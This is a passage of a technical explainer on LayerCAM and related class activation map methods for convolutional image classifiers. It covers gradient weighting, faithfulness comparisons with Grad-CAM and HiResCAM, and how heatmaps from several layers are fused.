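# LayerCAM and the use of several convolutional layers for finer class activation maps

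## Why heatmaps from the last convolutional layer are coarse

A class activation map is a heatmap laid over an image to show which parts raised a neural network's score for a class such as "dog" or "bicycle". Researchers use these maps to check what evidence convolutional networks, a type of image classifier, rely on. They also use the maps to locate objects without having to draw outlines for training, because the classifier learns only from labels for whole images.

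Most class activation maps come from a network's last convolutional layer. The network shrinks its feature grid as it processes an image, and by the last layer the grid is so small that the heatmap is blurry. *LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to get usable heatmaps from earlier layers, whose grids are finer, and to combine them with the coarse one.

### Channels, cells and a shrinking grid

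A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter is a block of learned weights, typically covering 3×3 positions. At each step, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the input values they cover and adds up the products. Most networks then set negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. Each filter therefore produces one grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the grid is a cell. A layer with 256 filters produces 256 feature maps on the same grid, and the next layer takes all of them as its input.

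The network shrinks the grid at a few steps, either by moving its filters two cells at a time instead of one or by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Each of these steps halves the grid's height and width. ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), halves the grid five times for a 224×224-pixel image. The last column of the table gives the size, in cells, of a 20×20-pixel object.

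| Grid | Channels | Pixels between cells | 20-pixel object, in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112×112 | 64 | 2 | 10×10 |
| 56×56 | 256 | 4 | 5×5 |
| 28×28 | 512 | 8 | 2.5×2.5 |
| 14×14 | 1,024 | 16 | 1.25×1.25 |
| 7×7 | 2,048 | 32 | 0.6×0.6 |

From the 56×56 stage on, the number of channels doubles each time the grid's width and height halve, which keeps the computation per layer roughly constant. The network loses detail about position but can represent more kinds of features.

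After the last stage, ResNet-50 discards position through global average pooling, which replaces each of the 2,048 feature maps with the average of its 49 cells. A final layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages, using separate weights for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that the lost positions are easy to recover. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. The class score $y^c$ is a weighted sum of averages, and the order of the two sums does not matter:

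$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{M^c_{ij}}$$

The inner sum $M^c_{ij}$ is the heatmap's value at one cell, and the grid of these values is the class activation map, or CAM. The score is the average of these values, apart from a constant offset that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. The map therefore divides the score exactly among the 49 cells, which most explanation methods cannot do.

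The derivation requires global average pooling directly before the final layer. Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16 have several fully connected layers there instead. Every output of these layers depends on every cell, so no single weight links a channel to a class. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with global average pooling and retrain the networks on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Most of the modified networks lost one or two percentage points of classification accuracy.

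Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got rid of the surgery. In place of the learned weight they use the gradient, which measures how much the class score changes when one activation changes slightly. Any standard network can supply it. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all the cells of a channel to get one weight $\alpha^c_k$, adds up the feature maps with these weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

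$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes negative values, which tend to belong to other classes in the image. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept these values, the share of ImageNet images on which the method failed to locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. In a network that ends in global average pooling, the gradient at every cell of the last convolutional layer is $w^c_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from a constant factor and the ReLU.

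### What 49 numbers can show

Neighbouring cells in a 7×7 map are 32 pixels apart in the input image, so each cell represents a square of 1,024 pixels. An object 20 pixels on a side covers 400 of them. The heatmap can highlight the square, but it can't show the object's shape or its position within the square.

To overlay the 7×7 map on the picture, software enlarges it to 224×224 by interpolation. The enlarged map changes gradually between cell centres, and this smoothness is easy to mistake for precision. With the usual bilinear interpolation, each of its 50,176 values is a weighted average of at most four of the original 49.

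Even the best possible 7×7 map can give a small object a bounding box that is much too large. Suppose a 20-pixel-wide object sits exactly at the centre of a cell, and that cell has heat 1 while all the others have heat 0. After upsampling, the heat falls to 0 over 32 pixels in each direction. Zhou and colleagues turn a map into a bounding box by keeping everything above 20% of the maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected region. Here that box is about 51 pixels wide and has more than six times the area of the object. A 5-pixel or 30-pixel object that produced the same map would get the same box.

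The evidence is even harder to locate than the size of a cell suggests, because the heat in a cell may come from pixels outside the 32-pixel square it covers. Each 3×3 filter combines neighbouring cells, so the region of the image that can influence an activation widens with every layer. By the last layer, that region is far larger than the square.

Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, whose last grid is 7×7, with a version modified to end in a 14×14 grid. A network failed on an image if none of its top five guesses had both the right class and an accurate enough box. The original failed on 49.34% of ImageNet validation images and the modified version on 43.00%. The comparison does not isolate grid size, because they also removed layers, added a new one and retrained. But the modified network was slightly worse at classification (13.2% top-5 error, against 11.3%), which should have raised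 its failure rate, so the finer grid probably explains much of the improvement. Even a 14×14 grid can be too coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps of that size as starting points for outlining objects, and in one failed example the bicycles were missing. They suggest that the bicycles were too thin for the grid.

Coarseness matters little for large objects. A dog that fills half the picture covers about two dozen cells of a 7×7 grid, and a blurred outline may be enough. According to *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), finer layers start to help when an object shrinks to about four cells.

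### Why an earlier layer is not a simple fix

A heatmap from an earlier layer is finer but less specific to the class. The Grad-CAM formula works at any layer, and ResNet-50's 56×56 grid has 64 times as many cells as its 7×7 grid. But an activation in a shallow layer, near the input, depends on a small patch of the image, and the filters there respond to features like edges and textures. An edge filter that is active along the outline of a cat is also active along the sofa and the window frame. Deeper layers combine these simple features into object parts and eventually into features associated with particular classes.

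Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that it located objects progressively worse in layers closer to the input. The change was more abrupt in a 200-layer residual network. Maps from its last set of blocks, which share one grid size, correctly located the cat and the dog in an example image, but maps from earlier sets, which have finer grids, did not. The researchers attributed this to the features in shallow layers, which each cover a small area of the image and capture only local detail.

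The averaging step is a second possible cause. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that one weight per channel can only scale a whole feature map or flip its sign everywhere. If the gradient is large at one cell and negative at another, the average hides the difference. At the last layer of a network with global average pooling, averaging loses nothing because the gradient is the same at every cell. In shallow layers, the gradient varies in size and sign across the image because later layers use an edge on the cat differently from an edge on the sofa.

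Suppose a channel that detects edges has an activation of 2 at four cells, which lie on the cat, the sofa, the window frame and the wall. The gradients of the "cat" score at these cells are 3, −1, −1 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by the average gradient, 0.25, so the channel contributes 0.5 at all four cells. The sofa gets as much heat as the cat, even though the edge on the sofa lowered the score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives 6, −2, −2 and 0, which makes the cat stand out. The channel detects edges on any object, so the class information comes from the gradients, and averaging them discards it.

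If shallow layers hold no information about a class, no weighting scheme can extract any, and the coarse map is the best available. The evidence suggests that they do hold some. *Relevance-CAM* (2021), which computes its weights differently, reports class-specific information even in shallow layers. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) truncates the gradients to reduce noise and draws useful information from shallow layers even though it keeps a single weight per channel. Averaging the gradients is therefore probably only part of the problem. LayerCAM drops the average and weights each activation by its own gradient wherever that gradient is positive.

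### Marking the object and explaining the score

Whether a finer map is better depends on its purpose. A map can show where the object is or which parts of the image the class score depended on. These often coincide, but training doesn't guarantee it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. An accurate explanation of that classifier highlights the road, which makes it a bad map for a user who wants to find the car.

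Two common tests measure how well a map marks the object. The pointing game counts a hit if the heatmap's hottest point lies inside the annotated object, and the score is the share of hits. Intersection over union (IoU) is computed by thresholding the heatmap to get a region, then dividing the area where this region overlaps the annotated one by the total area the two cover. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers report it as a percentage. A coarse grid affects the two tests differently. The ideal 7×7 map described above scores a hit in the pointing game because its peak lies on the object, but its box has an IoU of only 0.15. If the object is shifted 16 pixels sideways so that it straddles two cells, a peak at either cell's centre misses it by 6 pixels.

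Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct, because a low value may mean that the network relied on the background. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and keeps the negative values. They prove that, for a network ending in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM's map from the last convolutional layer is an exact breakdown of the class score, as CAM's is for networks with global average pooling. They tested such a network, a variant of ResNet-34, on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects. Grad-CAM's map was less faithful but had a higher mean IoU, 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM, apparently because averaging the gradients tends to spread the heat over more of the object.

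In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) built a network to show that heatmaps can highlight regions the network does not use. They took a variant of VGG-16 and set to zero the weights connecting the lower part of its last grid to the classifier, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no influence on any score. The network still had a top-five accuracy of 87.0% on the ImageNet validation set. They then tested it on two sets of pictures, each picture with one object in the unused strip and another of the same class above it, and compared the heatmap's strength inside the strip with its strength overall. On this scale 0 is correct, and a map with equal heat everywhere would get about 49. Grad-CAM got 22.7 on one set and 21.6 on the other. HiResCAM got 0.0 on both, because the gradient of an activation that cannot affect the score is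 zero. A pointing game on the lower object would have counted Grad-CAM's highlighting of it as correct, even though the network had not used that object.

Draelos and Carin conclude that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful. That standard is hard to apply to shallow layers because their proof covers only the last convolutional layer, and they know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for an arbitrary layer of an arbitrary network. Researchers therefore have to evaluate maps from earlier layers by experiment.

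One kind of experiment changes the image and measures the effect on the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 photographs and checked whether the patches that changed the score most were also the hottest in the map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, better than 0.208 for CAM but still weak. The deletion test refines this idea by removing pixels from hottest to coolest, which should make the score fall quickly if the map is right. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, which should make the score rise quickly. In both tests, the half-erased photographs are unlike anything in the training data, so some of the change in the score may come from the damage itself.

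The weight randomisation test instead replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and makes the heatmap again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. Draelos and Carin report that Grad-CAM passed this test when Adebayo and colleagues ran it, but Guided Grad-CAM, an earlier attempt at finer maps by the Grad-CAM team, failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the upsampled Grad-CAM map by a sharp-edged, pixel-level gradient image, and its maps still looked convincing after the weights were randomised. Sharp detail in a heatmap can therefore come from edges in the photograph, and the feature maps of shallow layers contain many of these edges.

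## How LayerCAM weights a single layer

LayerCAM weights each activation by its own gradient if that gradient is positive, and by zero otherwise. The map therefore leaves out evidence against the class.

### The rule

The network first processes the image as usual, which yields the activations $A^k_{ij}$ of the chosen layer. A single backward pass from the class score $y^c$ then yields the gradient at each cell of each channel. LayerCAM sets the negative gradients to zero and multiplies each activation by the resulting weight. It adds up these products over the channels and sets any negative total to zero:

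$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The sum runs only over channels, so the map keeps the layer's grid. The computation is about the same as for Grad-CAM. In TorchCAM, an open-source library of these methods, the two differ in one line, where Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the grid and LayerCAM applies a ReLU to them. tf-keras-vis, a similar library for TensorFlow, follows the same steps in the same order.

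The outer ReLU usually changes nothing, because the weights are never negative and, in most convolutional networks, the layer's activations have already passed through a ReLU. It matters when activations can be negative, for example when the software reads them before the layer's own ReLU.

In that case, the position of the inner ReLU also matters. A negative activation multiplied by a negative gradient gives a positive product, which LayerCAM discards. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) lists a similar method, Grad-CAM Elementwise, which applies the ReLU to the product and therefore keeps such products. The two methods give the same map when activations are non-negative, which the rest of this section assumes.

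### Three methods on four cells

Take a layer with two channels on a 2×2 grid. Write $G^k$ for the gradients of the class score in channel $k$:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM turn these numbers into three different maps:

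$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Grad-CAM}}\qquad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{HiResCAM}}\qquad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{LayerCAM}}$$

In Grad-CAM, channel 1 has a weight of zero because its gradients average to zero. Channel 2 has an average gradient of 0.25, so the map is a quarter of $A^2$. The map is highest in the top-left cell, where channel 2 is most active, even though the gradient there is −1, which means more activation there would lower the score.

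HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient. The top-left cell gets 2×1 from channel 1 and 3×(−1) from channel 2, a total of −1. The bottom-left cell gets −2 and the bottom-right cell gets 2. After the final ReLU, only the bottom-right cell has a nonzero value.

LayerCAM keeps the 2 from channel 1 in the top-left cell and discards the −3 from channel 2, so the cell gets a value of 2 even though the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. The value would still be 2 if channel 2's gradient there were −10. The bottom-right cell also gets a value of 2, but if the class score were just the sum of all these products, deleting the activations there would lower the score by 2, while deleting the top-left ones would raise it by 1. The bottom-left cell gets a value of 0 because its only active channel has a negative gradient.

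A short formula shows how the two per-cell methods are related. The positive part of any number $x$ is $(x+|x|)/2$. Applying this to every product gives

$$L^c_{ij}=\frac12\Big(\sum_k G^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}+\sum_k \big|G^k_{ij}\big|A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The first sum is HiResCAM's map before its final ReLU. The second adds up the absolute values of the products. In the top-left cell the sums are −1 and 5, which average to 2. A LayerCAM map therefore averages the net evidence for the class and the total influence of the channels in either direction. A cell gets a high value if its channels have large effects on the score, even when these effects cancel out.

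### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin consider a network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. That layer has a separate weight for every channel at every cell, and the class score is a bias plus a weighted sum:

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is that activation's weight, so HiResCAM's products are the terms the network adds up to get the score. Before the final ReLU, the map's values sum to the score minus the bias, and the value at a cell is how much the score would fall if the activations there were zero. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights of a channel with their average, which the network does not use to compute the score.

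The more faithful map does not necessarily look better. Draelos and Carin paid online workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs, collecting five answers per question. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's maps to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's map as the bigger one in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%.

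The guarantee also holds if global average pooling comes before the fully connected layer, but not for VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, or for shallow layers in any network. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend staying within the cases the guarantee covers. They also note that HiResCAM applied to the input image is the same as the older Gradient × Input method, whose results are too noisy to be specific to a class. Maps from shallow layers fall somewhere between these noisy results and the exact maps that the guarantee covers.

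Cai offers a weaker justification that applies to any layer. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Each member receives the average amount by which they raise the total, over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Cai treats the cells as the team and the class score as the winnings. Computing this exactly would take far too long, so Cai replaces the score with a linear approximation based on the gradient. Each cell then adds the same amount whatever the order, and this amount is HiResCAM's value before the ReLU. The argument depends on the accuracy of the approximation. Removing a cell is a large change, and a gradient describes only the effect of small ones. For a shallow layer, the change also passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the score.

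Neither justification holds for LayerCAM, because it drops the negative gradients. In the 2×2 example, the products sum to −1 but LayerCAM's heat sums to 4, so the map no longer divides up the score. A single cell's heat also no longer measures how the score would change without that cell.

Like HiResCAM and unlike Grad-CAM, LayerCAM always leaves a cell blank if nothing there can affect the score. If a cell is highlighted, at least one channel there has a positive effect on the score, but the cell's overall effect may be negative.

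### The case for dropping negative gradients

Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM to highlight the pixels that belong to an object, and they tested its maps on finding and outlining objects. For this purpose, a cell with a negative total can still be worth marking. Suppose a cat sits in front of a dog, and one cell covers the cat's ear and some of the dog's fur. If the ear lowers the "dog" score more than the fur raises it, HiResCAM leaves the cell blank even though it contains part of the dog, while LayerCAM marks it.

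Lerma and Lucas, in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, give a common intuition for using only positive gradients. The intuition is that negative gradients occur where the image shows features of another class, such as a cat when the target is "dog", so setting them to zero should keep the cat out of the map for "dog". But this can't be an advantage over HiResCAM, where a negative gradient lowers a cell's value instead of adding nothing. The two methods differ only on cells with evidence both for and against the class, and LayerCAM always gives those cells a higher value.

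Lerma and Lucas tested the change on Grad-CAM by averaging only the positive gradients of each channel. They used 4,219 photographs for which the network had originally given the right class a probability above 50%. They multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the areas where the heatmap values are low, and ran the network on the result. With positive gradients only, the probability of the right class after darkening was 16% higher on average than with ordinary Grad-CAM. It was 25% higher when they took the gradients from the score after the softmax. Results varied so much between images that the change probably made them worse for a large minority.

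The same experiment included Grad-CAM++, a popular variant with a more complicated formula for the channel weights. It beat the positive-only version by just 6% and 1% in the two settings, so most of its advantage over Grad-CAM seems to come from ignoring negative gradients. But the test may overstate how well both methods perform. Maps without negative contributions have no negative totals for the final ReLU to remove, so they may leave more of the photograph visible, which could raise the probability by itself.

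*Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, by Dong and colleagues, compares how well the methods' maps outline objects, using a single layer of a VGG-16 trained on PASCAL VOC 2012. Grad-CAM reached a mean IoU of 25.31%, LayerCAM 26.14%, and Grad-CAM with only positive gradients 26.23%. LayerCAM's small improvement therefore seems to come from dropping the negative gradients, and giving each cell its own weight added nothing at that depth. On KSDD2, a set of photographs of industrial surfaces with defects, single-layer LayerCAM scored 20.50%, below Grad-CAM's 25.73%.

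A method that keeps the negative gradients can still localise well. HiResCAM, which keeps them, was the strongest of the eight existing methods in the experiments of *SVD-Fusion CAM*, which include finding tumours in brain scans.

### A layer that feeds global average pooling

In many networks, including the usual versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, the last convolutional layer feeds global average pooling directly. Each activation then affects the class score only through its channel's average, so the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ at every cell, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use the same weights. LayerCAM uses them too, except that it drops every channel whose weight is negative:

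$$L^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_{ij}=L^{\text{HiResCAM}}_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1Z\sum_k w^c_kA^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad L^{\text{LayerCAM}}_{ij}=\frac1Z\sum_{k:\,w^c_k>0}w^c_kA^k_{ij}$$

LayerCAM cannot weight cells differently at this layer because the gradients do not differ between them. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from their ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 before they could compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM.

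LayerCAM drops negative weights, which can make the map less specific to the class. Suppose the target is "dog", and the network has a channel for fur with weight 2 and a channel for cat faces with weight −3. At a cell on a cat's face, both activations are 1. Leaving out the factor $1/Z$, the weighted sum is −1, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM leave the cell blank. LayerCAM drops the cat-face channel, which distinguishes the two animals, and gives the cell a heat of 2, so the cat shows up in the map for "dog".

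Cai criticises LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ for confusing locating objects with explaining a decision. One of Cai's tests uses a picture of a cat and a dog, with "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, as the target class. The network, a ResNet-18, rated this class the least likely of all. Cai argues that a good explanation should not focus on either animal. The formula above suggests why LayerCAM would struggle with this. The last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 channels, and some of those active on the animals are likely to have positive weights for the orchid. Software also usually rescales each map so that its hottest cell appears at full strength, which makes even weak evidence look convincing. A HiResCAM map, by contrast, can be blank if every cell's total is negative.

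The choice of class score also affects which channels LayerCAM drops. Let $p^c$ be the probability of class $c$ after the softmax. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{p^c}{Z}\Big(w^c_k-\sum_m p^m w^m_k\Big)$$

where $m$ runs over all classes. A channel now counts as positive only if its weight for the target is higher than its average weight across classes, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. Take a channel with weight 1 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", in an image where each class has a probability of 50%. Before the softmax its gradient for "dog" is positive, so LayerCAM keeps the channel. After the softmax the average weight is 2, the gradient is negative and LayerCAM drops it. TorchCAM defines LayerCAM with the score before the softmax, but Lerma and Lucas found that implementations of Grad-CAM differ on this point. Two LayerCAM maps of the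 same image may therefore differ for this reason alone.

### Noise in shallow layers

In shallow layers the gradient varies from cell to cell, and LayerCAM can use this variation. The guide *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* for the software library MMPretrain describes LayerCAM as working better "especially in lower layers". Several researchers object that the maps from those layers are still noisy.

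*Relevance-CAM* attributes the noise to shattered gradients, a problem that affects all gradient-based heatmaps of intermediate layers. A ReLU passes the gradient back where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Two neighbouring cells influence the score through different sets of ReLUs, so their gradients can differ sharply in size and even in sign although the image hardly changes between them. The effect grows with the number of layers between the chosen layer and the output. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) likewise argues that LayerCAM's gradients become noisy and discontinuous as the network gets deeper. *Poly-CAM* (2022) doesn't use gradients, to avoid their noise. All three papers propose competing methods, and stressing the problem strengthens their case.

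Despite its faults, averaging suppresses this kind of noise. If the errors in a channel's gradients were independent, averaging over the 3,136 cells of a 56×56 grid would leave an error 56 times smaller than the typical error in one cell. Cai defends Grad-CAM on similar grounds, arguing that gradients may be unreliable, but activations preserve the layout of the image, and a single weight per channel leaves that layout intact. LayerCAM weights each cell separately, so the errors at each cell pass directly into the map.

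Dropping the negative gradients also stops errors from cancelling across channels. Suppose 200 channels are active at a background cell, each with an activation of 1 and a gradient that is randomly 1 or −1. HiResCAM's total is 0 on average, but LayerCAM's is 100. Rescaling the map removes only the heat that all cells share, so differences between parts of the background remain. A patterned carpet that activates 200 channels will look more important than a plain wall that activates 60 and averages 30, even if neither has anything to do with the class.

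### Truncating the positive gradients

Dong and colleagues try to remove the noise by discarding small positive gradients as well as negative ones. They assume that larger gradients mark more important features and contain less noise. For each channel they find a threshold $t_k$, the $\delta$-th percentile of its positive gradients, and set everything below it to zero:

$$\tilde G^k_{ij}=\begin{cases}G^k_{ij}&\text{if } G^k_{ij}\ge t_k\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

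Any gradient-based method can then use $\tilde G$ in place of $G$. With $\delta=0$ all positive gradients remain, so LayerCAM does not change, and Grad-CAM becomes the positive-only version that Lerma and Lucas tested. Setting $\delta=20$ also removes the weakest fifth of the positive gradients in each channel. Because the threshold is relative, a channel whose gradients are all noise still keeps the largest 80% of its positive gradients.

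Without truncation, Grad-CAM maps from the five stages of VGG-16 had mean IoUs of 10.13%, 10.87%, 11.68%, 14.03% and 25.31% on VOC 2012, from the shallowest stage to the deepest. Adding all five maps gave 21.57%, worse than the deepest map alone. The table shows how truncation changed the result for maps that combine all five stages.

| Method, five stages added | VOC 2012, mean IoU | KSDD2, mean IoU |
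|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only ($\delta=0$) | 26.87% | 33.01% |
| Grad-CAM, weakest fifth also removed ($\delta=20$) | 28.34% | 35.37% |
| LayerCAM ($\delta=0$) | 30.83% | 28.92% |

On VOC 2012, dropping the negative gradients, which LayerCAM already does, improved the combined Grad-CAM map by 5.3 percentage points. Removing the weakest positive gradients as well added another 1.5 points.

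The rows with $\delta=0$ also isolate the effect of giving each cell its own weight, because they use the same layers and differ only in whether the method averages the gradients. Separate weights scored about 4 points higher on the VOC 2012 photographs and about 4 points lower on the surface defects. This may be because little besides the defect activates the channels on a uniform surface, so averaging would lose little information about position and still reduce the noise.

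Dong and colleagues also varied $\delta$ from 0 to 90 on KSDD2 for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and FullGrad, another gradient-based method. Each method's score rose and then fell as $\delta$ increased. Values up to about 40 generally helped, but at higher values the cut began to remove the defect itself. The curves for the training and test images were similar, so a user could choose $\delta$ on the training images. However, that requires some images with outlined objects, which these methods are meant to do without. Dong and colleagues suggest a small value above zero as an alternative.

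## How LayerCAM combines layers, and what must match first

The LayerCAM weighting gives one heatmap per layer. The full method then merges the heatmaps of several layers. The deep layer's heatmap gives the object's rough location, and the shallow layers' heatmaps add detail.

### The recipe

VGG-16 and ResNet consist of stages, which are runs of layers with the same grid size. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous gradient fusion class activation mapping*, describe LayerCAM as making a map for each stage and combining them. For a 224×224 image, the last convolutional layers of VGG-16's five stages have grids 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14 cells wide. The procedure is as follows:

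1. Run the image through the network once and store the activations of the last convolutional layer in each chosen stage.
2. Run one backward pass from the class score and store the gradients at the same layers.
3. Compute a map $M_l$ for each layer $l$ with the LayerCAM weighting.
4. Divide each map by its maximum and apply the tanh function.
5. Enlarge all the maps to a common grid by interpolation.
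6. At each position, keep the highest value found in any of the maps.

Writing $U$ for the enlargement and $F$ for the fused map, steps 4 to 6 are

$$\hat M_l=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\gamma M_l}{\max M_l}\Big),\qquad F_{ij}=\max_l\,U(\hat M_l)_{ij}$$

TorchCAM's code sets $\gamma=2$ and cites equation 9 of the LayerCAM paper for the tanh step. Zhang, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Spatial attention-based multilayer fusion method for high-quality class activation map*, say that LayerCAM merges maps by taking their maximum, and they use the same tanh formula in their own method.

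The tanh function makes faint heat much more visible because it rises steeply from 0 and then levels off towards 1. With $\gamma=2$, a cell at a quarter of its map's maximum gets 0.46, a cell at half gets 0.76 and the hottest cell gets 0.96.

### Why the maps need rescaling

Zhang and colleagues observed that shallow maps have much lower values than deep ones. This may be because shallow layers spread the class score over more cells. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the products of activation and gradient add up to the class score in every layer that all of the network's computation passes through. ResNet-50's 56×56 grid divides that total among 64 times as many cells as its 7×7 grid, so the average per cell is 64 times lower. Real networks have bias terms, and LayerCAM leaves out the negative products, so the actual ratio will not be exactly 64.

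Suppose a deep and a shallow map, already enlarged to the same grid, have the following values at four places in a photograph of a cat. The deep map is too coarse to separate the ear from the wall behind it. The shallow map separates them but has some noise on the carpet.

| Place | Deep map | Shallow map | Maximum of raw maps | Maximum after scaling and tanh | Average after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
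| Ear | 3 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Face | 10 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Wall | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Carpet | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Without rescaling, the combined map is the same as the deep map, except for a value on the carpet too small to see. Adding the raw maps would be no better, because the ear would get 3.08 and the wall 3. After rescaling, the ear scores as high as the face and clearly higher than the wall.

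However, the rescaled maximum raises the carpet noise from 0.2% of the fused map's peak to 48%. The wall also stays hot even though the shallow map has no heat there, because a low value in one map can never lower a maximum. LayerCAM's fusion therefore can't remove the deep map's blur, although it can add detail to it.

If every map gets the same tanh, as in TorchCAM, only the division by the maximum balances the layers. Because tanh always increases, the layer with the highest value at a position before the tanh still has the highest value after it. The tanh does change the contrast, which matters when somebody thresholds the map. Thresholding the fused map at 20% of its peak is like thresholding it at about 10% without the tanh. Zhang and colleagues describe the tanh as a way to raise the shallow maps to the level of the deep ones. If only the shallow map went through it, the carpet (0.46)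 would rise above the wall (0.30).

Dividing each map by its maximum also hides how strong its activations were, so a shallow map of pure noise ends up with the same peak as a deep map that highlights the object. Adding layers makes this worse, because a high value in one noisy map is enough to make a position high in the combined map. If each of five maps lit up a random 10% of the background, their maximum would light up 41% of it. Zhang and colleagues blame taking the maximum across layers for letting in features of other objects from the shallow layers. They instead average the rescaled maps and suppress every position below a set fraction of the highest average. In the example, averaging alone leaves both the wall and the carpet far below the cat.

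### One image, one class score and one grid

The maps must belong to the same image, as TorchCAM's *Class activation map* documentation specifies for its fusion function, and to the same class score. If the deep map is for "cat" and the shallow one for "dog", the maximum highlights both animals, with no sign of an error. This can happen if a script makes each map in a separate run and uses the network's top class each time, since a different crop of the image may change the top class. A different crop also moves the object, so the maps no longer line up.

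Computing one layer's map from the score before the softmax and another's from the score after it is a subtler mistake, because LayerCAM may drop a channel in one map and keep it in the other. Rescaling the maps cannot undo this. Taking all the gradients from a single backward pass, as TorchCAM does, avoids these problems.

The maps also need a common grid, because the same row and column cover different parts of the image in different layers. In a 224-pixel image, the cell in row 4 and column 4 of a 7×7 map is at the centre, while the same cell of a 56×56 map is centred 14 pixels from the top and left edges. TorchCAM enlarges the smaller maps to match the largest unless the user asks for another size.

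Interpolation can still misplace the heat. Some settings place the centres of a map's corner cells at the corners of the image. In a 7×7 map, these centres should sit 16 pixels from the edges, so heat near the border shifts outwards by up to 16 pixels. In a 56×56 map the shift is at most 2 pixels, so the coarse heat no longer lines up with the matching fine detail.

The order of scaling and enlarging also matters. Zhang and colleagues scale the map with tanh before enlarging it. This gives 0.48 halfway between a cell with the maximum value and a neighbour with 0, while enlarging first gives 0.76. For a single hot cell in a 7×7 map, enlarging first would widen the bounding box at the 20% threshold from about 51 to 58 pixels.

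### Layers without a usable grid

Some layers have no spatial grid to map. MobileNetV3 and several other networks contain squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each feature map to a single number, pass these numbers through two small layers and use the results to scale each channel. Many implementations write these layers as convolutions, so a script that collects every convolutional layer will include them.

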